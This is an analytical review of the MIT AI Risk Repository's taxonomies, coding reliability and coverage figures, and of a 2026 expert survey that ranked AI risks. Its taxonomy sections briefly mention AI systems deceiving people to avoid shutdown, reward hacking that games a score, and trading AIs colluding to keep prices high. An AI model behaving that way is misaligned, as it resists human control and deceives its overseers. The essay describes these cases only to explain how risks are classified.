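Yampolskiy called the line between pre-deployment and post-deployment "very blurry" for AI that improves itself, and suggested distinguishing instead between the time before and after it reaches advanced capabilities. Slattery and colleagues kept deployment as the dividing line, but they code a risk as "other" when a document describes it at both stages. For AI pursuing its own goals, 48 per cent of entries are coded "other", 33 per cent post-deployment and 18 per cent pre-deployment. For AI with dangerous capabilities, "other" and post-deployment each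 account for 45 per cent. Slattery and colleagues take this to mean that such risks may emerge several times during development and use, which seems right. It also means that the timing code is least informative for the most advanced systems, even though the order of events may be especially important for them.

The distinction between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks still works reasonably well for most present-day harms. For example, the taxonomy classifies 94 per cent of fraud risks as post-deployment, and how often developers have updated the model makes little difference to the victim.

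### What regulators can do with the shares

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these distributions to target interventions. But like the repository's other counts, the percentages measure attention in the literature, so an entry about aliens counts as much as one about biased hiring software. Of the 74 frameworks, 70 include at least one risk caused by AI and 65 include at least one caused by humans, so the totals also depend partly on how finely each author subdivided each kind.

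So a regulator shouldn't divide a budget 42 to 38 between controlling AI systems and controlling people. The gap is small anyway, and a different coder might well reverse it, because the coding depends so much on how a sentence about training data is worded.

The time at which a harm occurs isn't necessarily the best time to prevent it, so the timing figures of 62 per cent post-deployment and 13 per cent pre-deployment don't by themselves show that regulators should concentrate on products already in use. A biased hiring system, for example, does its damage after release, but testing the system and its training data beforehand might prevent it.

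The suggestion is more useful for a single kind of harm. Among entries on attacks against AI systems, 78 per cent have a human cause and 75 per cent are intentional, so criminal penalties and better security are obvious options. Among entries on false or misleading information, 87 per cent have an AI cause and only 9 per cent are intentional. Threatening users with prosecution would do little to prevent these harms, but requiring developers to test for accuracy might help. Privacy entries are more mixed, with 60 per cent attributed to AI and 26 per cent to humans. A regulator could filter them by entity and read each set separately, because a model that leaks its training data and a person who uses the model to steal that data may need different rules.

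## How does the Domain Taxonomy classify what can go wrong?

The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as privacy and security, and 24 subdomains, such as fraud. They grew out of a scheme for language models that had no category for many of the risks in the database.

### From six risk areas to seven domains

The starting scheme was *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It has six risk areas:

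1. discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
2. information hazards, such as a model leaking someone's personal details
3. misinformation
4. malicious uses
5. harms from human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
6. environmental and socioeconomic harms

As Slattery and colleagues reproduce it, the scheme divides these areas into 20 risks. Weidinger and colleagues classed ten as already observed and the other ten, including fraud and help with code for cyberattacks, as anticipated. The Domain Taxonomy doesn't keep this distinction, so a user can't tell from an entry's subdomain whether the harm has ever happened.

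Slattery and colleagues chose the scheme because it was broad and much cited, and because its authors had revised it over several publications. Saeri first tried it on 100 entries. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers or failures of governance. Weidinger and colleagues wrote about models that produce text for a user, but most of these risks are not about harmful text, and competition between developers is not a property of a model.

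After Saeri discussed the results with Slattery, the scheme gained a seventh area for technical failures. Its second area now included security, and its sixth included competition and governance.

Saeri then coded another 100 entries. The team reworded several categories to cover AI other than language models and dropped a category for lethal autonomous weapons it had created one round earlier. The team didn't explain the removal in its record of changes, but the final descriptions put most risks from such weapons under malicious use, because people usually decide to use the weapons.

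AI welfare was harder to place, since the possible victim is the AI. The team put it in the domain on AI system safety, reasoning that "safety" can also mean protecting the interests of AI systems from humans.

In the third round, Saeri coded the remaining 577 entries. The subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals had come to include both what systems do and what they can do, so the team split it in two, bringing the total to 23 subdomains. Graham wrote a long description of each subdomain based on its entries, and all the authors reviewed the descriptions.

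The revision changed the scheme substantially. Of the current 24 subdomains, 11 contain nothing from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper, and those 11 hold about 42 per cent of the entries that the team has assigned to a domain. Under the original scheme, the team would have had to omit these entries or put them in categories that didn't fit.

### The seven domains and their subdomains

Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to a domain. The table gives each subdomain's share of those entries and the percentage of frameworks that mention it. The framework percentages are out of 72 because they exclude the two frameworks without classifiable risks.

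| Domain | Subdomain | What can go wrong | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | A system stereotypes people or treats them worse because of their group | 6% | 63% |
| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Users see hateful, violent, explicit or dangerous material | 8% | 33% |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | A system works less well for some people, such as speakers of smaller languages | 1% | 16% |
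| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | A system leaks or correctly infers sensitive information | 5% | 56% |
| | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers exploit weaknesses in an AI system or in its software and hardware | 7% | 34% |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | A system gets facts wrong, without anyone meaning it to | 3% | 37% |
| | 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem | Personalised or mass-produced content leaves people without shared facts | 1% | 16% |
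| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI to deceive, watch or steer whole populations | 6% | 51% |
| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People use AI to attack computers or to make or use weapons | 5% | 60% |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, blackmail or humiliate others | 5% | 37% |
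| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust a system too much or become emotionally dependent on it | 4% | 33% |
| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand over decisions and lose skills or control of their lives | 3% | 34% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | A few companies or states control AI and gain most from it | 4% | 41% |
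| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Workers lose jobs, pay or good conditions | 4% | 44% |
| | 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | AI output undercuts creative and skilled work | 2% | 32% |
| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race one another and neglect safety | 1% | 21% |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Laws and oversight fail to keep up | 4% | 27% |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | AI uses up energy, water and materials | 4% | 38% |
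| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | A system acts against human goals or values | 7% | 49% |
| | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | A system is able to do things that could cause mass harm | 5% | 26% |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | A system fails at its task or breaks down in unusual conditions | 8% | 56% |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency | Nobody can explain how a system reached its decision | 3% | 30% |
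| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People mistreat AI systems that can feel | <1% | 3% |
| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Several AI systems interact in harmful ways | 3% | 7% |

The two percentages can differ a lot. Toxic content has more entries than any other subdomain except 7.3 but appears in only a third of frameworks, probably because authors who design safety tests for chatbots list each type of toxic content separately. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in nearly twice as many frameworks but have fewer entries.

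### Where the borders are hard to draw

The risk of someone making a weapon with the help of AI could belong in two subdomains. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and 7.2 covers AI systems that are able to help with them. The published descriptions overlap, and both include nearly the same risk. Under 4.2, Slattery and colleagues write that AI with specialised knowledge of bioengineering could make it easier for more people to design bioweapons. Under 7.2, they write that a model may guide a human collaborator step by step through creating a weapon.

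Coders follow the source's wording, so their choice between 4.2 and 7.2 probably depends on whether the sentence is about a terrorist or a model. The causal codes fit that explanation, since the entity is a human in 76 per cent of entries in 4.2 and an AI in 90 per cent of those in 7.2. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, has entries only in these two subdomains. Anyone who wants to find everything in the database on AI and biological weapons has to read both subdomains.

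The distinction is still useful, because a company can test a model for dangerous abilities before anybody has misused it. But the group's later survey asked for separate ratings of the two subdomains from experts, who may not all have distinguished them in the same way. If a system uses its ability to deceive people to avoid being shut down, the risk belongs in a third subdomain, 7.1, because the system is now pursuing a goal of its own.

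The difference between false information (3.1) and disinformation (4.1) is intent. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling day because its data are out of date has produced false information. The same sentence would be disinformation if a campaigner deliberately had the chatbot write it and sent it to a million voters, even though a voter who missed the election would suffer the same harm.

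The Domain Taxonomy sorts some risks by intent as well as by type of harm. Its fourth domain covers harms that people cause on purpose, although intent is already one of the three categories in the Causal Taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues report that most risks in this domain are intentional, and they interpret the pattern of intentional risks as a sign of concern about deliberate misuse. But that finding is largely true by definition for the fourth domain. The domain's size is better evidence of concern, since it has 16 per cent of entries and appears in 73 per cent of frameworks.

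Misalignment (7.1) and a lack of capability or robustness (7.3) can both make a system do something its developers didn't want. In 7.3, the system may lack a skill, meet a situation unlike its training data, react badly to small changes in its input, or contain a bug. In 7.1, the system may be competent but pursue the wrong goal. For example, it may learn to get a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

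One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a more capable system would solve the problem. Greater capability would probably fix a medical model that misreads unusual scans, but a system that games its score might only get better at gaming it.

This doesn't settle every case. Slattery and colleagues describe a healthcare system that schedules patients efficiently but ignores justice, and classify this as a lack of moral reasoning under 7.3. One could equally say that the system's goals conflict with human values. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, is also hard to classify. The team places it under 7.1, although it appears in the unfamiliar situations that 7.3 covers.

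The team also treats "Goodhart's law", "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "mesa-optimization" as different names for one phenomenon, in which AI optimises a measure instead of the real goal. That is roughly right for the first three but not for mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a model needn't be gaming any measure. Researchers who work on these problems would probably want 7.1 to be divided further.

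### One risk, one code

Slattery and colleagues use AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that fits more than one domain. Suppose a source describes a group that uses a language model to write thousands of false news stories before an election, each adapted to a different kind of reader. The stories are false, which suggests subdomain 3.1. If enough people believe them, voters may no longer agree on basic facts, which fits 3.2. The group spreads them deliberately and on a large scale, which fits 4.1. If the source emphasizes how persuasive the model is, 7.2 could also apply.

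The Domain Taxonomy has no "other" option, so coders must pick the single most relevant subdomain. In this case they should pick 4.1, because it explicitly covers deliberate falsehoods and the description of 3.1 excludes them. Other overlaps are less clear, and the team gives no general rule for resolving them.

Each entry is coded only once, so the shares of the seven domains add up to 100 per cent, but some subjects look smaller than they are. Misinformation has 5 per cent of entries and malicious use has 16 per cent, a gap that may overstate how much less often frameworks cover false content than misuse. If every entry in 4.1, the part of malicious use that includes disinformation, also counted as misinformation, the misinformation share would rise to about 11 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because 4.1 also contains surveillance, but the published tables don't separate the two.

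The rule also affects the coverage figures. Two frameworks on the misuse of generative AI, one by Emilio Ferrara and one by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, have entries in 4.1 but none in the misinformation domain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, deals with risks such as security weaknesses, military escalation and market manipulation. Because these all arise from interactions between AI systems, the paper counts as covering only one of the 24 subdomains.

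### The twenty-fourth subdomain

The paper by Hammond and colleagues is very probably why the taxonomy grew from 23 subdomains to 24. At the end of 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to publish changes to its risk definitions along with new frameworks. The paper was one of nine frameworks it added in April 2025, and multi-agent risks had become a subdomain by then.

Slattery and colleagues don't explain the decision, but they cite the paper in their description of the subdomain and follow its division of failures in groups of AI systems into three types. In miscoordination, the systems share a goal but interfere with each other. In conflict, they compete, for instance over shared resources. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to, as when trading systems learn to keep prices high together.

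None of the 56 frameworks the team had collected before April 2025 has an entry in this subdomain. Either none of them lists such a risk, or the team didn't go back and recode them. The second is possible because Yampolskiy's paper, which was in the first release, warns about groups of AIs. But the extractors may not have recorded that warning as a risk.

The next version, in December 2025, added two more frameworks that mention multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative announced no further subdomains with that version, despite adding documents on robots and AI scientists.

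### What the coverage figures measure

The average framework mentions only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that used a single framework as a checklist would typically miss two-thirds of them. Coverage ranges from 1 subdomain to 20, and only 13 of the 72 frameworks mention more than half. The broadest, by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, leaves out unequal performance, the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort and AI welfare. Frameworks that the team added after the first release mention an average of 9.3 subdomains, compared with 7.8 for the original ones.

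A low count can also mean that the taxonomy has no good place for a subject. For example, Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker's 2023 framework on how AI harms animals counts as covering only environmental harm. That subdomain's definition refers to data centres, materials and carbon footprints, which have little to do with harms such as an automated farm mistreating its animals.

Some subdomains are rare in the frameworks for a similar reason. Unequal performance appears in only 16 per cent of them, probably because many authors treat it as a case of unfair discrimination, which appears in 63 per cent.

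The two least often covered subdomains are AI welfare and rights, which appears in two frameworks (3 per cent), and multi-agent risks, which appears in five (7 per cent). Slattery and colleagues regard both as emerging areas that most authors have yet to include. They argue that AI welfare deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

The newness of the subject explains the 7 per cent figure for multi-agent risks fairly well. All five frameworks that cover them date from 2024 or 2025 and are among the 18 that the team added in April 2025 or later. If nobody recoded the older documents, five out of 18, or 28 per cent, is a better estimate than 7 per cent of how often recent authors raise the subject. The estimate is still rough, because it rests on only 18 documents, which the team didn't choose at random.

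Novelty doesn't explain well why so few frameworks mention AI welfare, since one of the two that do dates from 2016. Many authors who list risks *from* AI are presumably thinking of harm to people, and would leave out harm to AI systems even if they took it seriously. The rule against including documents on a single category of risk is also part of the explanation. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, to argue that the subject needs attention, but the paper isn't one of their 74 frameworks.

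Read strictly, the same rule would have excluded the paper by Hammond and colleagues, which is entirely about multi-agent risks. With that paper included, multi-agent risks make up 3 per cent of all entries, drawn from only five frameworks. About three times as many frameworks mention competitive dynamics, which make up only 1 per cent of entries. AI welfare seems to have three entries, judging by its published percentages, which are all thirds. One specialist paper on AI welfare could have multiplied that number several times, even if other authors gave the subject no more attention.

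## How complete and reliable are the classifications?

Slattery and colleagues tested whether two people chose the same documents, but not whether two people would put the same risk in the same category. In the journal version, they write that they have run no formal validation study and that coders from outside the team should now test inter-rater reliability, which is how often people working independently put the same item in the same category.

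| Step | Who did it | Agreement figure in the methods section |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | Two people, independently | 21 of 23 practice records |
| Reading full texts | One person, with a second reading a tenth | All of about nine documents |
| Screening papers found through citations and experts | One person | None |
| Copying risks into the database | Five people, each working alone | None |
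| Assigning risks to categories | Three people, each working alone | None |

Agreement during screening was high, but the figures come from small samples. Two readers who disagreed about one document in five would still agree on nine in a row about 13 per cent of the time. For the last two steps, the team relied on practice rounds and regular meetings, which presumably made its members more consistent. Slattery and colleagues concede that having two people extract and code every risk would have made bias or error less likely.

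### What 91 per cent agreement can mean

Agreement on 21 of 23 records is 91 per cent. How impressive that is depends on how often the two screeners would have agreed by chance, and that depends on how many records they accepted. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The table gives three ways the screeners could have reached the same 91 per cent.

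| Both accepted | Both rejected | Disagreed | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 2, both accepted by the same person | 91% | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 2, one accepted by each person | 84% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 11 | 2, one accepted by each person | 50% | 0.83 |

In the middle row, each person accepted 2 of the 23 records. If each had chosen their two at random, they would have agreed on a given record 84 per cent of the time, with both rejecting it 83 per cent of the time and both accepting it less than 1 per cent of the time. Slattery and colleagues don't give the actual split, but it was probably closer to the first two rows than to the third, because few randomly selected records are relevant.

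Two coders testing the classifications would also agree sometimes by chance, and more often on some categories than on others. If they ignored the text and chose at random in the proportions that the team has published, they would agree on timing 46 per cent of the time, because most risks are coded as post-deployment. They would agree on entity 36 per cent of the time and on the subdomain only about 5 per cent. An observed agreement of 80 per cent would therefore give a kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.79 for subdomains but only 0.63 for timing.

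### Indirect evidence on the coding

Some of the 74 documents are successive versions of much the same text, so comparing their classifications gives a rough check on reliability. The database includes both a 2021 report and a 2022 conference paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, whose scheme was the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues classified both as covering the same 13 subdomains. This suggests the coding was consistent, though the coders knew these papers unusually well.

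The 2024 interim and 2025 full editions of the international report on AI safety also have similar classifications. Each covers 11 subdomains, and ten of them are the same. The eleventh is overreliance in the interim edition and lack of capability or robustness in the full edition. Either the writers changed their emphasis, or the coders treated a similar passage differently.

The coders have also rejected entries at a fairly steady rate. In the first release, they discarded 5.5 per cent and set aside another 8.4 per cent as too vague. For entries added since then, the rates are about 4.6 and 7.5 per cent, assuming nobody reclassified the older ones. This suggests the standard for a usable entry hasn't changed much, but the rates don't measure how consistently the coders assign usable entries to categories.

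Without a reliability test, some of the results are hard to interpret. Among entries on the centralisation of power, 35 per cent are coded as intentional, 33 per cent as unintentional and 31 per cent as "other". Slattery and colleagues suggest that where the codes are this mixed, the literature may be less consistent or the risk more complex. But the coders may have read similar sentences in different ways, and guessing would also produce a roughly even three-way split.

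Disagreement between coders would affect some results more than others. The classifications attribute 42 per cent of risks to AI and 38 per cent to humans, a difference of about 60 out of 1,480 entries. That lead would disappear if a second coder moved about 30 entries, or 2 per cent of the total, from AI to humans. Post-deployment risks outnumber pre-deployment risks by 62 to 13 per cent, and a second coder would have to move about 360 entries to erase that lead.

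The published shares could be roughly right even if many individual codes are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. But when someone filters the database for, say, unintentional privacy risks caused by AI, wrong codes still hide relevant entries or add irrelevant ones.

The missing test would take little work. Two outsiders could code 200 random entries, and if they agreed on 80 per cent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, can't substitute for this test because an automated process assigns its labels under the repository's taxonomies.

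### Which frameworks are missing

The database may lack a whole kind of harm, or it may contain every kind in the wrong proportions. The team needs only one framework that mentions a harm to create a category for it, so the list of 24 subdomains is probably more reliable than the share of risks in each.

The repository admits only documents in English, but it still includes Chinese research. Of its 20 most cited documents, five have a first author in China or Hong Kong, five in the United States, five in Britain, and the other five in Germany, Australia or Turkey. The 13 documents added in December 2024 widen the range only slightly. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, their authors come from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada, China and Germany. No first author in the top 20 works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Language is unlikely to be the main reason, because much research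 from those regions is in English, and ranking documents by citations favours well-known institutions. But the language rule would exclude a risk framework that a government published only in Portuguese or Japanese.

The team also excluded documents on a single industry. Slattery and colleagues accept that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, may do better with a specialised taxonomy. A particular failure of diagnostic software may be missing from the repository even if someone has described it elsewhere.

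Their own counts don't quite support their claim that most of the frameworks focus on language models rather than on newer concerns such as AI agents. Thirteen documents are about large language models, ten about generative AI and eight about general-purpose AI. Even counting all of these as language models, the total is 31 of 74. Another 27 don't define the type of AI, so a risk that one author had in mind for a chatbot may be listed beside another author's concern about a robot, with nothing in the entry to distinguish them.

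Medical reviews normally also rate the quality of each study. Slattery and colleagues describe no such step in their methods, although their documents include 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints and 15 reports. Omitting it is defensible for a list of possible harms, since a real danger may first appear in a poorly argued paper, but harder to defend for the percentages, where entries from weak and strong documents count equally.

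The last database search was in April 2024, and every later addition has come from a recommendation. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 recommendations and accepted half. From then until December 2025, it received 78 and accepted nine, or 12 per cent. The lower acceptance rate may mean that few suitable frameworks remain outside the repository, or that the people making recommendations have run out of frameworks to suggest while others they have never heard of continue to appear. Repeating the original search would help show which explanation is right, and two and a half years is a long time to go without one in this field.

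### Numbers that don't add up

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries with the Causal Taxonomy. They found too little information in 136, discarded 87, and don't account for the remaining 22. The figures are the same in the accepted manuscript and the *Patterns* version, so the gap isn't a printer's error.

The gap hardly affects the results. Even if all 22 entries were usable and had the same cause, no share would change by more than about one percentage point.

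The paper's figures for the entity codes are also inconsistent. The main table gives humans 38 per cent and "other" 20 per cent, but elsewhere they are 37 and 21 per cent. With AI at 42 per cent, both sets add up to 100, so they probably come from slightly different versions of the spreadsheet. One percentage point is about 15 entries.

Some percentages in the supplement are also too low for their counts. For example, 65 of 74 documents include a risk with a human cause, which is 88 per cent, but Slattery and colleagues give 85. Six of the nine percentages in that passage would be correct with a total of 75 instead of 74, possibly because someone counted an extra row. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but the spreadsheet is a better source than the paper when a few percentage points matter.

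Slattery and colleagues report screening 7,945 of 17,288 records, or 46 per cent, but they probably screened a smaller share of the records from databases. Their flow diagram shows 13,171 records from databases and 4,192 from citations and experts, with a slight overlap. If the team screened the second group separately, all 9,343 unread records came from the databases, and the screeners read only about 3,800 of the 13,171 database records, or 29 per cent. The team probably did screen them separately, because each screener began with a random 1 per cent, and their combined total of 264 is twice 1 per cent of 13,171. Even 29 per cent is well above the 10 per cent that their stopping rule required.

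The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of Version 4 referred to "over 1,700 coded risks". The team has extracted that many entries but coded only about 1,500 of them. One discarded entry read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain how regulation would cause harm.

Figures from older versions can mislead readers more than any of these errors. *MIT launches living AI risk repository*, a summary of the first release by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives the 2024 shares of risks attributed to humans and to AI, which are now out of date.

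### One cyberattack, several classifications

Two official documents in the database show how the repository's categories compare with other schemes: the Generative AI Profile (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The 2026 edition of that report isn't among the 74 frameworks. The table uses the Queensland and MIT coders' classifications of the two documents.

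| Covered by | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Both | Unfair discrimination; privacy; disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm |
| NIST only | Toxic content; false information; overreliance; lack of transparency |
| Safety report only | Fraud; power centralisation; inequality and jobs; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
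| Neither | Unequal performance; attacks on AI systems; pollution of the information ecosystem; loss of human agency; competitive dynamics; governance failure; dangerous capabilities; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

By this count, NIST covers 10 subdomains and the safety report 11, but they share only six. The four subdomains that only NIST covers mostly concern what a system produces and how people use it, while several of the five that only the safety report covers concern the economy or the loss of control over AI.

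Both official documents cover cyberattacks, which the repository divides among three subdomains. If a criminal uses a language model to write malware, the risk belongs under cyberattacks and weapons. If the criminal corrupts the model's training data, it belongs under attacks on AI systems. If a developer finds that the model can break into computers, it belongs under dangerous capabilities. Both documents have entries only in the first of these subdomains.

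NIST's guide to generative AI probably covers attacks on AI systems, but under the same heading as attacks that use AI. Each entry gets only one code, so a heading that covers both would count for one subdomain and leave the other blank. The safety report may likewise cover dangerous capabilities under a heading that was coded to another subdomain.

A blank in the coverage table can mean that a document omits a risk or combines it with a related one. The repository's finer division is useful because protecting a model from intruders and stopping people from misusing it are different jobs. But a company choosing between NIST's profile and another framework should read both rather than reject one because the repository shows a gap.

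### Objections to long lists

The repository drew some scepticism as soon as it came out. *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks*, a news report from August 2024, questions whether anyone would use it, given that AI regulation around the world was a "hodgepodge" with conflicting aims. It also questions whether agreement about the risks is enough to produce competent regulation. Many safety evaluations have serious limitations that a database of risks won't necessarily fix.

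This is a fair objection to any claim that a shared vocabulary will by itself improve policy, but it is less damaging to the repository as a reference work. In VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, Slattery said researchers previously had to spend a lot of time reviewing scattered literature or rely on a few frameworks that might omit relevant risks. The repository can save them that work even if no government adopts its categories.

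Double counting arises because a category and each of its subcategories are separate entries. Counting frameworks instead of entries avoids this, but still counts the same people repeatedly if they published several related frameworks. Three of the 12 frameworks that mention unequal performance across groups are by Weidinger and colleagues. These aren't three independent opinions, though counting them more than once may be reasonable because each is a separate publication.

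The most serious objection is that the list doesn't prioritize risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. The database can't support their claim that the mapping can reveal "safe harbors" for innovation, areas where people understand the risks and can manage them. A risk may have many entries because people understand it well or because they are alarmed and confused about it, and the codes don't distinguish the two.

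Slattery and colleagues also suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This could stop a company from forgetting a risk, but it could also encourage the company to write a paragraph on each subdomain and treat the job as done. One subdomain might be a hundred times more dangerous for its product than another. Slattery and colleagues use the word "relevant" in similar advice to auditors, but users must still judge what is relevant, which is the hard part.

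The group's defence is essentially that listing risks comes before ranking them. Slattery told VentureBeat in 2024 that the next phase of research should show which risks most concern experts, and which matter most to particular groups, such as developers or large users of AI. That order is reasonable, since experts can't rate a risk that nobody has shown them. But it means the repository alone is a poor guide to where money or attention should go, and the group's later survey of experts was its first attempt to provide that guidance.

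## Which risks did 272 experts put first?

The experts thought the most likely causes of a catastrophe by 2030 were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. They gave each about a one-in-five chance of causing one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm. A financial loss alone can meet that definition, so the experts did not predict a one-in-five chance of a million deaths.

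Noetel, the paper's corresponding author, wrote the first draft and did the formal analysis with Graham. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, and two of its employees are among the paper's 188 authors. According to the authors, the bank reviewed the design but didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The repository has less close ties to its own funder, which had no part in the design.

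The author list is so long because many members of the expert panel also co-authored the paper. It includes Stephen Casper, who had a supervising role on the repository; Rokas Gipiškis, whose framework covers more of the repository's subdomains than any other; and Simon Mylius, whose scale for grading harm the team adapted. A few people can have little effect on an average of 80 or 120 answers, but the panel wasn't wholly independent of the people behind the categories it rated.

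### Three rounds of questions

In a Delphi study, researchers put the same questions to a panel several times. After each round, members see one another's answers and reasons without names and may change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. Repetition helps members resolve differences that arise only from reading a definition differently, without requiring those who really disagree to reach a consensus.

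The team collected the first ratings in September 2025 and ran further rounds in October and November. Participants saw charts of the others' answers, along with their comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made keeping them the easiest choice. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

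The team invited people from a database it had compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a self-nomination form online, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the database and the nominations, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. If "completed" means taking part at all, the other 109 panel members came through the form or the networks. If it means finishing all three rounds, 51 of those who finished came through those two routes.

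To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role (such as at an AI laboratory, government AI agency or policy think tank) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. The team checked this with screening questions at the start of the survey. All but three of the 272 experts met the experience requirement, and 228 met both.

Of the panel members, 102 worked for universities, 12 for government and nine for frontier AI companies. Of the 211 whose region the team recorded, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Just over two-thirds of the panel were men.

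The experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. On average, each claimed expertise in eight of the 24 subdomains. Lack of transparency had the most raters, with 163, and environmental harm had the fewest, with 34.

### From 100 points to a probability

For each risk, panel members each spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues described every level for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table shows three of these areas.

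| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
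| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The following answer is invented, to show the calculation:

| Level | Points | Contribution to mean severity |
|---|---|---|
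| 1. Negligible | 5 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| 2. Minor | 15 | 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 |
| 3. Substantial | 40 | 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 |
| 4. Severe | 25 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 15 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |
| Total | 100 | 3.30 |

This person's mean severity is 3.30 and their probability of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The published figures are averages over everyone who rated the risk. If a second invented expert put 5 points on catastrophe, the average probability for the two would be 10 per cent.

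Risks can rank differently by mean severity than by probability of catastrophe. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" has a mean of 3. So does an expert who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic", but the second expert sees a 50% chance of catastrophe and the first sees none.

The bottom of the scale is nearly useless for rating total worldwide harm over five years. One panel member noted that a single court case where a lawyer relies on invented citations could cost $10,000, which rules out "negligible". A single death anywhere is enough for "substantial", and several members mentioned suicides linked to chatbots. With so little room below 3, it isn't surprising that the highest mean severities are almost identical.

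Each expert answered twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept these descriptions short because they thought a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They concede that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

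### The top five

Saeri and colleagues chose their top five by mean severity under business as usual. The table lists them by probability of catastrophe instead.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
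| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

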